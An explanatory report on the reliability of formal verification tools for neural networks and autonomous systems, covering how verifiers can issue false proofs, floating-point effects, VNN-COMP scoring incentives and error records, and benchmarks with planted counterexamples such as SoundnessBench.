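# Can formal verification tools for autonomous and learning-based systems be trusted?

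## What a verifier does and how its answer can be wrong

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input within the requirement's scope. Engineers have long applied formal verification to circuits and to railway and aircraft software, and over the past decade researchers have extended it to neural networks and autonomous systems. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without external supervision and control. Driverless cars and aircraft that steer themselves along a taxiway fit this definition. Both usually rely on neural networks, which are functions whose parameters, often millions of them, are set by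 training. Nobody can predict a network's behaviour by reading its parameters.

Programs called verifiers produce most of the proofs about autonomous and learning-based systems. A verifier takes a system and a property and tries to prove that the system has the property or to find a violation. Like any other program, it can contain bugs, which is why DigiCosme, a French research network in computer science, wants verification tools to be verified themselves. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) imagine autonomous systems that redo their own verification after deployment, and remark: "Verifying the autonomous reverifier then becomes a challenge!" Verifiers have issued some false proofs. How far anyone should rely on a verifier's proof depends on the exact claim being proved and on how the verifier arrived at the proof.

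### System, property and verdict

A verifier needs a mathematical description of the system. Leahy and colleagues point out that for complex systems, engineers often verify a model, a simplified description that keeps the characteristics relevant to the requirement. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxiing aircraft as a standard case. The model has four parts: a camera, a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position from the image, a controller that steers the aircraft based on that estimate, and equations for the aircraft's motion.

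The property is the requirement written in equally exact form. For example, "The aircraft never leaves the taxiway" becomes |cte| ≤ d, where cte (cross-track error) is the sideways distance from the centre line and d is a fixed limit in metres.

The problem is simpler to state for a neural network by itself. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as an implication: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. The most common instance is robustness. For an image that the network labels correctly, X contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some small amount ε, and Y contains the outputs that still give the correct label the highest score. A proof shows that no disturbance of up to ε per pixel can change the label.

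A verifier reports that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the tool could not determine which. A counterexample is a concrete input or run that violates the property. Researchers on neural networks often write UNSAT and SAT for the first two verdicts. The terms come from logic, where a formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. Here the formula describes a violation, so SAT means that a counterexample exists, and UNSAT means that none exists and the property holds. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes this convention.

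### The tools

Four kinds of tool do most of the work on autonomous systems.

- Neural network verifiers take a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, list α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum among others; the largest networks within reach have millions of parameters.
- Probabilistic model checkers, chiefly PRISM and Storm, take a model in which some steps happen by chance and compute how likely an event is, such as the aircraft leaving the taxiway.
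- Model checkers for agent programs explore the possible runs of a decision-making program. Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, applies the method to the choices of a "cognitive agent", a program with explicit goals and beliefs that controls the decisions of a larger system.
- Theorem provers, or proof assistants, such as Coq and Isabelle, check a formal proof step by step against the rules of a logic. A person usually guides the proof, with some automated help.

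Fisher and colleagues note that a regulator sometimes needs to know why a system acted. In their example, a speeding car may have the wrong value for the speed limit, or it may have chosen to speed as the only way to avoid an accident. A model checker can tell these cases apart if the car is controlled by an agent program that stores its beliefs and goals as separate items. A neural network has no such items to inspect.

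Researchers have also applied software verifiers written for ordinary code to the source code of neural networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that 3 per cent of the verdicts from seven such tools were incorrect. One autonomous system may need several kinds of tool. In some of the work on the taxiing aircraft, a probabilistic model checker analyses the whole system using facts about the perception part from a neural network verifier, so a fault in either tool can make the final claim wrong.

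### Three senses of "non-deterministic"

The literature on these tools uses "non-deterministic" for three unrelated things, and a guarantee that covers one of them may not touch the others.

One way to model what may happen next is open choice, in which the model lists several possibilities without giving their likelihoods, so the verifier has to cover them all. Mitra and colleagues describe a model of the taxiing aircraft in which a table replaces the camera and the network. For each true position, the table lists every estimate the network might return, and the proof assumes the worst one at every step.

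The network's errors can also be modeled as random. A second analysis of the same aircraft counts how often the network mistakes one position for another on a set of images, and uses these frequencies as probabilities. The verifier then calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. The accuracy of this result depends on how well the images reflect the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.

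Many models mix the two. In a Markov decision process, some steps are free choices and others are random with known probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian may wait or step into the road, and a car's detector misses a pedestrian in the road with probability 0.02. The model doesn't give the probability that the pedestrian steps out, so the verifier reports the maximum over the two choices. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 0.02 whatever the pedestrian does.

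The remaining sense is run-to-run variation. In theory, a program with fixed parameters and a fixed input has exactly one output, but in practice it returns slightly different numbers on different runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) traces this to parallel hardware and software that may perform the same additions in a varying order. The designer did not model this variation, and a verifier can handle both open choice and chance correctly without accounting for it.

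### Soundness, completeness and replay

A verifier is sound if it never claims that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. Either condition is trivial to meet alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. As Szász and colleagues observe, a program that searches for a counterexample and answers "holds" when it finds none is complete, because a property that holds has no counterexample. However, this program is unsound, because the search can miss a counterexample that exists.

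Definitions of soundness and completeness vary slightly between authors. Liu and colleagues count a mistaken "violated" as a failure of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier to produce only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples. The difference matters less than it may seem, because one of the two errors is much easier to catch than the other.

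*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a small example in which the system is f(x) = x, the inputs lie within 0.1 of 1, and the property is f(x) ≥ 1. A verifier returns the counterexample x = 0.99. Anyone can check it without understanding or trusting the verifier, because 0.99 lies within 0.1 of 1 and the output, 0.99, is less than 1. If the verifier had answered that no counterexample exists, there would be no single input to check. To confirm that answer, someone must repeat the reasoning over the whole input set, or the verifier must supply a certificate, which is data that lets another program confirm the answer.

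A false alarm therefore tends to be discovered at once. A false proof, meaning a verifier's claim that a violated property holds, can go undetected until someone finds a counterexample. People who compare verifiers face the same difficulty. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field's annual competition treats a problem as robust when no participant finds a counterexample, on the assumption that the verifiers are sound.

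If the output lies very close to the threshold, the result of a replay may depend on the arithmetic of the machine that runs it. Replaying a single run also cannot confirm a probability. One simulated departure from the taxiway shows that the event can happen, but not whether its probability is 0.001 or 0.01.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Two techniques underlie most current neural network verifiers, and a network with two neurons is enough to show both. The function ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Let

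f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2,

and let the property be f(x) ≤ 1.5. A little algebra settles the matter by hand. Up to x = 1 the second term is zero and f(x) = x; beyond that, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of f is [0,1] and the property holds with room to spare. With thousands of neurons nobody can do this algebra, and the verifier works with ranges instead.

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, ranges that contain every value a network can produce. Its simplest form uses plain intervals. As x runs over [0,2], ReLU(x) stays within [0,2]. The quantity x − 1 runs over [−1,1], so ReLU(x − 1) stays within [0,1]. To subtract one range from another safely, the verifier must allow for the worst pairing at each end:

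[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

This gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2] for f. The upper end, 2, exceeds 1.5, so the verifier has not proved that the property holds. It has not found a violation either, since the range may include values that f never takes. The method is sound because the range always encloses the true values, but incomplete because the range may be too wide to show whether the property holds.

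The computed interval is too wide because plain intervals do not track that both terms depend on the same x. An upper end of 2 would require ReLU(x) = 2 and ReLU(x − 1) = 0 at the same time, hence x = 2 and x ≤ 1. Troxell and colleagues use this effect to build hard test problems. They pair neurons that receive the same signal with different offsets, so that the difference can never be negative, but a method that treats the two neurons independently may compute a lower bound below zero. The function f is such a pair, with offsets 0 and −1.

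Branch and bound, the usual remedy, splits a verification problem into smaller cases until each can be settled. Splitting at x = 1 settles the left half immediately. On [1,2] the intervals still give [0,2], so the verifier splits again at 1.5.

| Piece of the input | Range of ReLU(x) | Range of ReLU(x − 1) | Computed range of f | Is f ≤ 1.5 proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | no |
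| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | yes |
| [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | no |
| [1, 1.5] | [1, 1.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | yes |
| [1.5, 2] | [1.5, 2] | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] | yes |

The pieces [0,1], [1,1.5] and [1.5,2] cover all the inputs, and the verifier has its proof.

Proving a tighter bound this way takes more pieces. To the right of 1, a piece of width w gives an upper end of 1 + w, so proving f ≤ 1.01 needs a hundred pieces there. The property f ≤ 1 is also true, but no finite number of such pieces proves it. Verifiers that aim at completeness can instead split on whether each ReLU neuron passes its input through or outputs zero. On [1,2] both neurons pass their inputs through, so the expression simplifies to x − (x − 1), and a verifier that keeps track of x as a symbol obtains exactly 1. The number of such cases is finite, though n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations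 of states. Szász and colleagues write that verifiers of this family differ mainly in how they choose the splits and how they solve the pieces, and much of the complicated code is in those two steps.

### A false proof

Suppose a programmer makes an easy mistake when coding subtraction and has the verifier subtract the second interval's lower end from the first's lower end, and the second's upper end from the first's upper end: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − c, b − d]. For f, the faulty verifier computes [0 − 0, 2 − 1] = [0, 1].

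That is the true range of f. The verifier now proves f ≤ 1.5 without splitting. It also proves f ≤ 1, which the correct rule could not prove with any number of pieces, so a developer comparing the two versions on this example would prefer the faulty one.

Now take

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1,

with the property g(x) ≤ 0.5. Both terms range over [0,1]. The faulty rule gives [0 − 0, 1 − 1] = [0,0], and the verifier reports that g ≤ 0.5 holds. But g(1) = ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1. On this interval g(x) is simply 2x − 1, which exceeds 0.5 for every x above 0.75, a quarter of all the inputs. The correct rule gives [−1,1] and the honest answer "unknown", after which a split or a trial evaluation at x = 1 would expose the violation.

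Applying the faulty rule amounts to assuming that both terms reach their lowest values at the same input, and likewise their highest values. This is true for f, where both terms rise with x, but not for g, where one term rises while the other falls. Branch and bound doesn't catch the error, because the verifier splits only the cases that the bounds leave undecided, and the false bound leaves none. For both f and g, the verifier returns only UNSAT, without a proof that anyone could check.

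### Rounding and the order of operations

So far the numbers have been exact, but computers mostly work with floating-point numbers, which store a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. The common double-precision format keeps 53 significant binary digits. It cannot represent every whole number above 2⁵³, and the next number it can represent after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2.

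Szász and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. A machine working from left to right cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly and rounds it to 2⁵³, so subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the sum gives 1. Their example assumes rounding downwards, but the usual rounding to the nearest number gives the same results because it resolves this tie towards 2⁵³. The result also depends on the number format. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision, which keeps fewer digits, and 1 in double precision.

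A neural network mostly computes long sums. A graphics processor splits each sum among many units that work in parallel, and if it doesn't combine the partial results in a fixed order, the total can vary from run to run.

Rounding affects verification in two ways. The first is that the verifier computes its bounds in floating-point arithmetic, and if it rounds a bound in the wrong direction, the bound may exclude a value the network can reach. In the table above, two pieces have an upper end of exactly 1.5, the threshold. Binary arithmetic represents 0.5 and 1.5 exactly, so rounding causes no error there, but with numbers that binary cannot represent exactly, an error in the last digit would decide the verdict. Careful verifiers round every lower end down and every upper end up. Applied to 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, this gives the range [0,2], which contains the true value, 1.

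The other effect of rounding is on the network being verified. The real-arithmetic network is the mathematical function computed without rounding. The deployed network is the one that runs on particular hardware and software, with rounding. A verifier may compute correct bounds for the real-arithmetic network and still prove nothing about the deployed one. Szász and colleagues stress that exact arithmetic inside the verifier would not help, because it would only make the bounds on the real-arithmetic network more exact.

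### Where faults arise

The trusted base of a verified claim is everything that must work correctly for the claim to be true. If a verifier gives only a verdict, the trusted base includes at least the following parts, and an error in any of them can produce a false proof.

A verifier's algorithm may be wrong, or correct only under a condition. Liu and colleagues call all the methods in their survey sound, yet they describe the original version of one, DLV, as sound under an assumption about the shape of its search tree. They also leave the effect of floating-point arithmetic on the verifiers outside the survey's scope, so "sound" in such a survey describes the method on paper.

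The code may depart from the algorithm. The subtraction slip is a fault of this kind if the design document stated the rule correctly. Zhou and colleagues note that an implementation can be unsound even when its theory is sound. The code also includes any external software the verifier calls. They describe a case from the 2023 competition in which Marabou reported every instance of one benchmark as verified, and the unsound results came from its use of an external solver.

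A verifier can miss a violation because of rounding or tolerances in its arithmetic. Numerical solvers commonly accept a condition as met if it fails by less than some tiny amount, so the verifier can miss a counterexample that violates the property by a similar amount. Troxell and colleagues found several numerical tolerance concerns in popular verifiers, as well as an implementation bug.

A verifier reads a network from one file and a property from another, and converting both into its own internal form may change the problem. If it reads pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 where the network expects 0 to 255, it will prove a theorem about the wrong set of images. Such errors can go unnoticed for years, as a well-known case from ordinary software shows. In the 1980s Jon Bentley published a proof that a binary search procedure, which looks up an entry in a sorted list, was correct. In 2006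 Joshua Bloch pointed out that the proof fails for languages such as C, whose integers have a maximum size, because the sum of two positions in a very large list can overflow. The proof had treated machine integers as mathematical ones. A verifier makes the same kind of substitution when it treats a deployed network as if it computed with exact real numbers.

When the specification is wrong, a verifier can work correctly and still prove the wrong property. Suppose an engineer sets d to the full width of the taxiway, when the distance from the centre line to the edge is only half that. A sound verifier may then prove |cte| ≤ d for an aircraft that rolls across the grass. In a textbook example, the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

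The line is not always easy to draw in practice. *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems* (Redfield, 2019), a set of slides from the US Naval Research Laboratory, lists as an open challenge how to tell a failure caused by an incorrect specification from one caused by an incorrect model of the environment. Dennis likewise treats assumptions about the environment as something engineers must validate separately, by monitoring the system as it runs. Fault depends on where the error was introduced. If engineers supply an environment model that omits crosswinds, the verifier has still worked correctly as long as its theorem is true of that model. But if the verifier drops the crosswinds while converting the model, the proof is false and the verifier is at fault.

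## Disagreements between tools in verification competitions

If one verifier answers SAT on a problem and another answers UNSAT, we can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing the true answer. Running many tools on the same problems is therefore an easy way to look for false proofs. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, ran what they describe as the first experimental comparison of neural network verifiers.

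This comparison only works if every tool answers exactly the same question, so all the problems are converted to one form. Extra layers at the end of the network compute a single number that is positive where the property is satisfied and negative where it is violated. The verifier then has to find the sign of that number's minimum over the allowed inputs. For the function f of the previous section and the property f(x) ≤ 1.5, the number is 1.5 − f(x) and its minimum is 0.5, so any tool that reports a violation has a fault.

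Comparing tools' results can expose a false proof only if some tool produces a counterexample. If none does, a proof and a failed search both appear as UNSAT.

### How VNN-COMP scores an answer

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) sets out the competition's rules. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost.

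A tool earns 10 points for proving a property that holds or for finding a valid counterexample, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. It scores zero if it times out, crashes or returns "unknown".

The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so a tool that reports a violation (SAT) must submit a concrete input that causes it. The organisers then run the network on that input. If the output violates the property, the SAT verdict stands, and every tool that reported no violation (UNSAT) has made an error. If the input is missing or fails the check, the SAT verdict counts as an error. When no tool submits a valid counterexample, every UNSAT verdict on that instance counts as correct.

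### When a guess pays

Suppose a tool cannot settle an instance and answers "holds" anyway. Let p be the chance that this answer draws the penalty. The expected number of points is

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p,

which is positive when p is below 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. Below that chance, guessing scores better on average than admitting "unknown".

The guess is penalised only if the property is violated and another tool finds a counterexample. A false guess that no tool refutes earns the same 10 points as a real proof. If a fifth of the unsettled instances are violated and competitors find counterexamples for a quarter of those, the chance of a penalty, p, is 5 per cent. Each guess then gains 2 points on average, even though 20 per cent of the guesses are false.

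The penalty is also weaker than it looks. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and the 2026 results show that a negative total counts as zero. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 86 penalties for the verifier NeuralSAT on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. NeuralSAT finished that benchmark with −3,270 points and a score of 0, so further errors there would not have lowered its score.

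At least one entrant, SobolBox, gives UNSAT verdicts without proving them. It samples many inputs, searches near the most promising ones for extreme outputs, and answers UNSAT if none of the outputs it has computed violates the property. Its entry in the 2025 report describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Two error counts from the same runs in 2025

While preparing the VNN-COMP 2025 report, the organisers noticed for the first time that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another, because the two machines rounded differently. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the organisers had therefore decided to publish two sets of results. In one, a counterexample counts only if it violates the property outright when replayed on the organisers' machine. In the other, it also counts if the replay misses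 a violation by no more than 10⁻⁶.

The regular track gave these figures. The "errors" columns include SAT verdicts without a valid counterexample as well as refuted UNSAT verdicts.

| Tool | UNSAT accepted, zero tolerance | Errors, zero tolerance | UNSAT accepted, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Errors, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 5 | 1,370 | 17 |
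| SobolBox | 1,122 | 55 | 740 | 437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 0 | 1,072 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 2 | 908 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 | 810 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 0 | 728 | 19 |

A more lenient check of counterexamples finds more errors because each additional counterexample that the organisers accept refutes every UNSAT verdict on the same instance. In the table, each tool's rise in errors equals its fall in accepted UNSAT verdicts. SobolBox, for instance, lost 382 accepted UNSAT verdicts and gained 382 errors. The number of SAT verdicts credited to each tool did not change.

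Neither column gives the exact number of false proofs. The strict check can reject a counterexample that was genuine on the machine where a tool found it, so a false proof goes uncounted. The lenient check can penalize a correct proof. For example, the earlier function f has a maximum of exactly 1, so the property f(x) ≤ 1.0000005 holds, and a sound verifier may prove it. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, any output above 0.9999995 passes as a violation. A rival can then submit x = 1, where f(x) = 1, and the verifier loses 150 points for a correct proof.

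Whether guessing was worthwhile for SobolBox depended on which check was used. Under the strict check, at most 55 of its 1,177 UNSAT verdicts (4.7 per cent) were wrong, which is below the 6.25 per cent at which guessing breaks even. Under the lenient check, more than a third were wrong, but its overall score fell only from 593.3 to 529.0, as one would expect if a benchmark's score cannot drop below zero. According to Wu, the only change in the ranking was that the tools in fifth and sixth place swapped positions.

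### The counterexample check of 2026

For 2026 the organisers replaced the two sets of results with a single four-step procedure. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the constraints changes the problem, because an instance with no counterexample may have one when the constraints are loosened. One tool could then prove the original property and another refute the relaxed one, and both would count as correct.

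1. The submitted input must satisfy the input constraints exactly, with no tolerance.
2. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed environment, with set versions of Python, of the ONNX file format for networks and of ONNX Runtime, the program that executes such files. The run uses the processor and not the graphics card.
3. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns full points and refutes every UNSAT verdict on the instance.
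4. If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample goes into a separate class, "correct with tolerance". It also earns full points, but it refutes nobody.

Under these rules, the verifier that proved f(x) ≤ 1.0000005 keeps its points, and so does the tool that submitted x = 1. Two opposite answers can therefore still earn 10 points each on the same instance, but a near miss no longer harms a tool with a valid proof. The drawback is that some genuine counterexamples no longer count against an opposing tool either, because they violate the property on the machine where they were found but fall just short in the reference run.

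Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run rounds its arithmetic, so it doesn't compute the real-arithmetic network that many verifiers analyze. The check also runs on whichever type of machine the team chose for its tool, so the processor may vary. A fixed environment makes the verdict on a borderline input repeatable within the competition, but it doesn't show how the same network would behave elsewhere.

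### A common format for properties

Some disagreements arise because the tools were solving different problems, not because of their proofs. Since its second edition, VNN-COMP has distributed properties in a format called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that version 1.0 had no formally described syntax and no standard parser, the code that reads a file into a program. Every team wrote its own parser, and the tools came to accept slightly different versions of the language.

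In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) list 35 incorrect results for NeuralSAT. They attribute all of them to constraints the tool misread in a single benchmark, so its proof method may have worked correctly but on the wrong property.

The old format also forced people to alter the networks. It could not express conditions that relate outputs to inputs, so the designers of a benchmark based on a controller for a taxiing aircraft added a connection that copies the inputs into the output. Another team needed sines and cosines to describe the constraints of a power grid, so it added them to the network as extra layers. These changes were made by hand, and a mistake in one would change what every verifier checks, so it would not cause them to disagree.

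Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict typing rules, and it can express nonlinear conditions and properties of several networks at once. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* also announces parsers for several programming languages and a standard way to start a verifier from the command line. The parser library for the proof assistant Agda includes a machine-readable definition of what each query means.

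Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track came in both the old and new formats, but the change is not complete. Tools fell back to version 1.0 for constructs they did not support, and one newcomer, Agate, still used its own parser, which could not read strict inequalities. The organisers plan to drop the old version in 2027.

### Where the errors of 2026 occurred

Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and eight of them drew penalties on the regular track.

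| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on a benchmark with planted counterexamples |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | a benchmark with answers known in advance |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted images of digits, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
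| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | a benchmark with answers known in advance |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | a benchmark with planted counterexamples |

Agate received the most penalties, but they are probably the least worrying. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, and the organisers' replay caught them, as it is meant to. On safeNLP, two tools together settled all 1,080 instances, with 662 violated and 418 proved. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the 418, so at least 58 of its 86 penalties fell on violated instances. The published totals don't separate faulty counterexamples from false proofs, so it is unclear whether NeuralSAT submitted faulty counterexamples for those instances or wrongly answered UNSAT.

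Of the 180 penalties given to tools other than Agate, 140 came from safeNLP, whose networks are among the smallest in the competition, with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. Four tools reported proofs on it, including α,β-CROWN on all 18 instances, and none drew a penalty. Tools found counterexamples for more than half of the safeNLP instances but for none of the VGGNet16 instances, so the difference in penalties doesn't show that verifiers are more reliable on large networks.

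The same is true of three other benchmarks in the regular track. Together with VGGNet16, they account for 484 of the track's 3,373 instances, and no tool produced a valid counterexample for any of those instances. A program that always answered "holds", without analysing the network, would have received full marks on all four benchmarks.

Five tools finished without a penalty. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall, with 1,947 accepted UNSAT verdicts. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Its clean record is evidence of reliability, since it could have been penalized on hundreds of violated instances, but only for the benchmarks where counterexamples were found.

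### The vision transformers of 2023

In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team proposed one of those four benchmarks, a set of problems on vision transformers, which are image classifiers whose structure makes them harder to bound than simpler networks. The team deliberately used two small networks, with two and three layers, and the property to verify was robustness to changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. Before fixing the benchmark, the team ran a strong search for counterexamples and discarded every image for which it found one. It also discarded images that a basic verifier could already handle, and kept 100 for each network.

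Marabou reported all 200 instances as verified. Nobody had a counterexample, so the verdicts earned Marabou the full 100 points for the benchmark. It finished second in the competition with 594.1 points, but would have come no higher than fourth without those verdicts. A soundness problem came to light after the competition. In a note in their report, Brix and colleagues trace it to Gurobi, the commercial optimisation program that Marabou called.

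The official table of incorrect results for 2023 lists NeuralSAT, NNV and α,β-CROWN. It omits Marabou, although Marabou had produced the year's largest known batch of unsound verdicts. Nobody has shown that these 200 properties are violated, and many may hold, but Marabou's answer was no evidence either way. Zhou and colleagues later confirmed this using properties with planted counterexamples. The same version of Marabou also "verified" some of these properties on a vision transformer.

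The benchmark is still in use, and its description now includes a warning that the filtering may prevent it from revealing unsound verifiers. By contrast, the same team's benchmark on ordinary image classifiers keeps about 18 per cent of instances with known counterexamples to help reveal such verifiers.

The vision transformer benchmark produced a similar result in 2026. ACT, a framework from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 instances as verified, while the next best tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, reported 123 and 70. On a benchmark of standard image classifiers, however, ACT reported 35 proofs and α,β-CROWN 127. ACT may simply have a better method for transformers, and its developers built in a check that compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network. No one has refuted any of its 200 verdicts. But the competition offers no way to distinguish this result from Marabou's,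 and an independent test on transformers with known violations would be more informative than another year of points for verdicts that no other tool contradicts.

### Competitions for software and for controllers

SV-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers of ordinary software, gives 2 points for correctly stating that a program meets its specification and 1 for finding a real bug. It deducts 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a missed bug. Guessing that a program is correct gains points on average when 2(1 − p) exceeds 32p, where p is the chance that the guess is wrong. This holds when p is below 1/17, almost the same threshold as in VNN-COMP.

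SV-COMP checks each answer against an expected verdict rather than against other tools' answers, so a tool that declares a buggy program correct loses 32 points even if every other tool misses the bug too. The expected verdicts can still be wrong. SV-COMP also asks each tool for a witness, a file that supports its verdict, which separate programs called validators try to confirm. A witness for a bug guides the validator to the failing run, while one for a correct program supplies facts that should make the proof easier to redo.

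VNN-COMP has witnesses only for violations. Its organisers want to use known answers as the reference for benchmarks that have them, and eventually to require proofs for UNSAT verdicts.

Both competitions mostly test tools on one program or one network at a time. ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for tools that analyse physical systems under computer control, has a category for neural networks in a closed loop. In this category, the network controls a vehicle or a pendulum, whose movement changes the network's next input. The tool must compute bounds that contain every path the system can take over a period of time. CORA and NNV, which also enter VNN-COMP, can handle such problems.

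Tools that analyze closed-loop systems compute enclosures, which can be compared in more detail than one-word verdicts. Every sound enclosure contains all the true paths, so if two tools' enclosures do not overlap at some moment, at least one tool is wrong. A simulated path that leaves an enclosure also reveals a fault. An unusually tight enclosure may come from a better method or from a bug like the subtraction error in the previous section. ARCH-COMP aims to compare what the tools can do rather than to find their errors, and it has no equivalent of the 150-point penalty.

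### What agreement cannot show

One instance from 2026 shows how much depends on which tools enter. It concerns ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Seven tools found a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so in half a second. NeuralSAT, n2v, SuperSimple and SobolBox found none, and nnenum received a penalty. If only these last five tools had entered, no counterexample would have been on record, and any of them could have earned 10 points by wrongly answering "holds".

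Adding tools helps less if they fail on the same instances. Suppose each of two verifiers issues a false proof on 1 per cent of violated instances. If their faults are unrelated, both fail on about 1 violated instance in 10,000. If half of each tool's false proofs come from a library they share, both fail on at least 1 in 200.

The thirteen entrants of 2026 were far from independent. SuperSimple computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library at the core of α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT, Bright, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN all list Gurobi as a requirement, and ACT and nnenum can also use it. n2v is a Python successor to NNV from the same university, and the group behind nnenum also made Vibecheck. Several teams that share no code have implemented the same published bounds, so an error in the mathematics would affect all of their tools.

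Tools can also share an assumption. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verification algorithms implicitly reason about the network as if it were computed in real arithmetic. Agreement among these algorithms therefore does not establish how the deployed network behaves.

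## Tests whose correct answer is known in advance

Two verifiers that share a faulty library can agree on a false proof, and both will get credit for it in a competition. A test problem with a known answer avoids this because the tester compares each verdict with that answer, not with another tool's verdict.

A test can catch a false proof only if the property is known to be violated, with a counterexample that the tester can replay. Problems whose properties provably hold, like those of Troxell and colleagues, can expose false alarms but not false proofs.

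Violated problems are easy to make, but most of them do not test the part of a verifier that produces proofs. Verifiers usually begin with an attack, a quick search for a counterexample. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random allowed input and takes small steps that lower the score of the correct class relative to the others. Whenever a step leaves the allowed set, PGD moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. If the attack succeeds, the tool returns SAT without attempting a proof. A useful test problem therefore needs a counterexample that the tester knows but the attack misses.

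### Planting and hiding a counterexample

SoundnessBench is a collection of verification problems whose correct answers are known in advance. Zhou and colleagues trained small networks from scratch so that each one contains violations at chosen places. They first posted the paper in December 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted it a year later.

For each network, the program creates artificial data by drawing 20 random points and giving each a random label from two classes. It surrounds each point with a box of half-width ε, where ε is 0.2 or 0.5, and the boxes do not overlap. In ten of the boxes, it also picks a point near a corner by moving every coordinate of the original point by 98 to 100 per cent of ε. Zhou and colleagues combine two training objectives to make the network misclassify this point but classify the rest of the box correctly.

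The first objective creates the violation. It adds a penalty of

max(0, s − t + 0.01),

where t is the score of the chosen wrong class at the planted point and s is the score of the correct class. The penalty reaches zero once t exceeds s by 0.01, so training has no reason to widen the gap any further. The standard training loss would keep widening it, and a wide gap makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find.

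The second objective makes the violation hard to find. In each pass through the data, PGD searches all 20 boxes for misclassified inputs, and training corrects the network on those inputs. This conflicts with the first objective, and correcting the network on new inputs tends to undo earlier corrections. The program therefore stores the inputs that PGD found over the last 300 passes and trains on all of them together.

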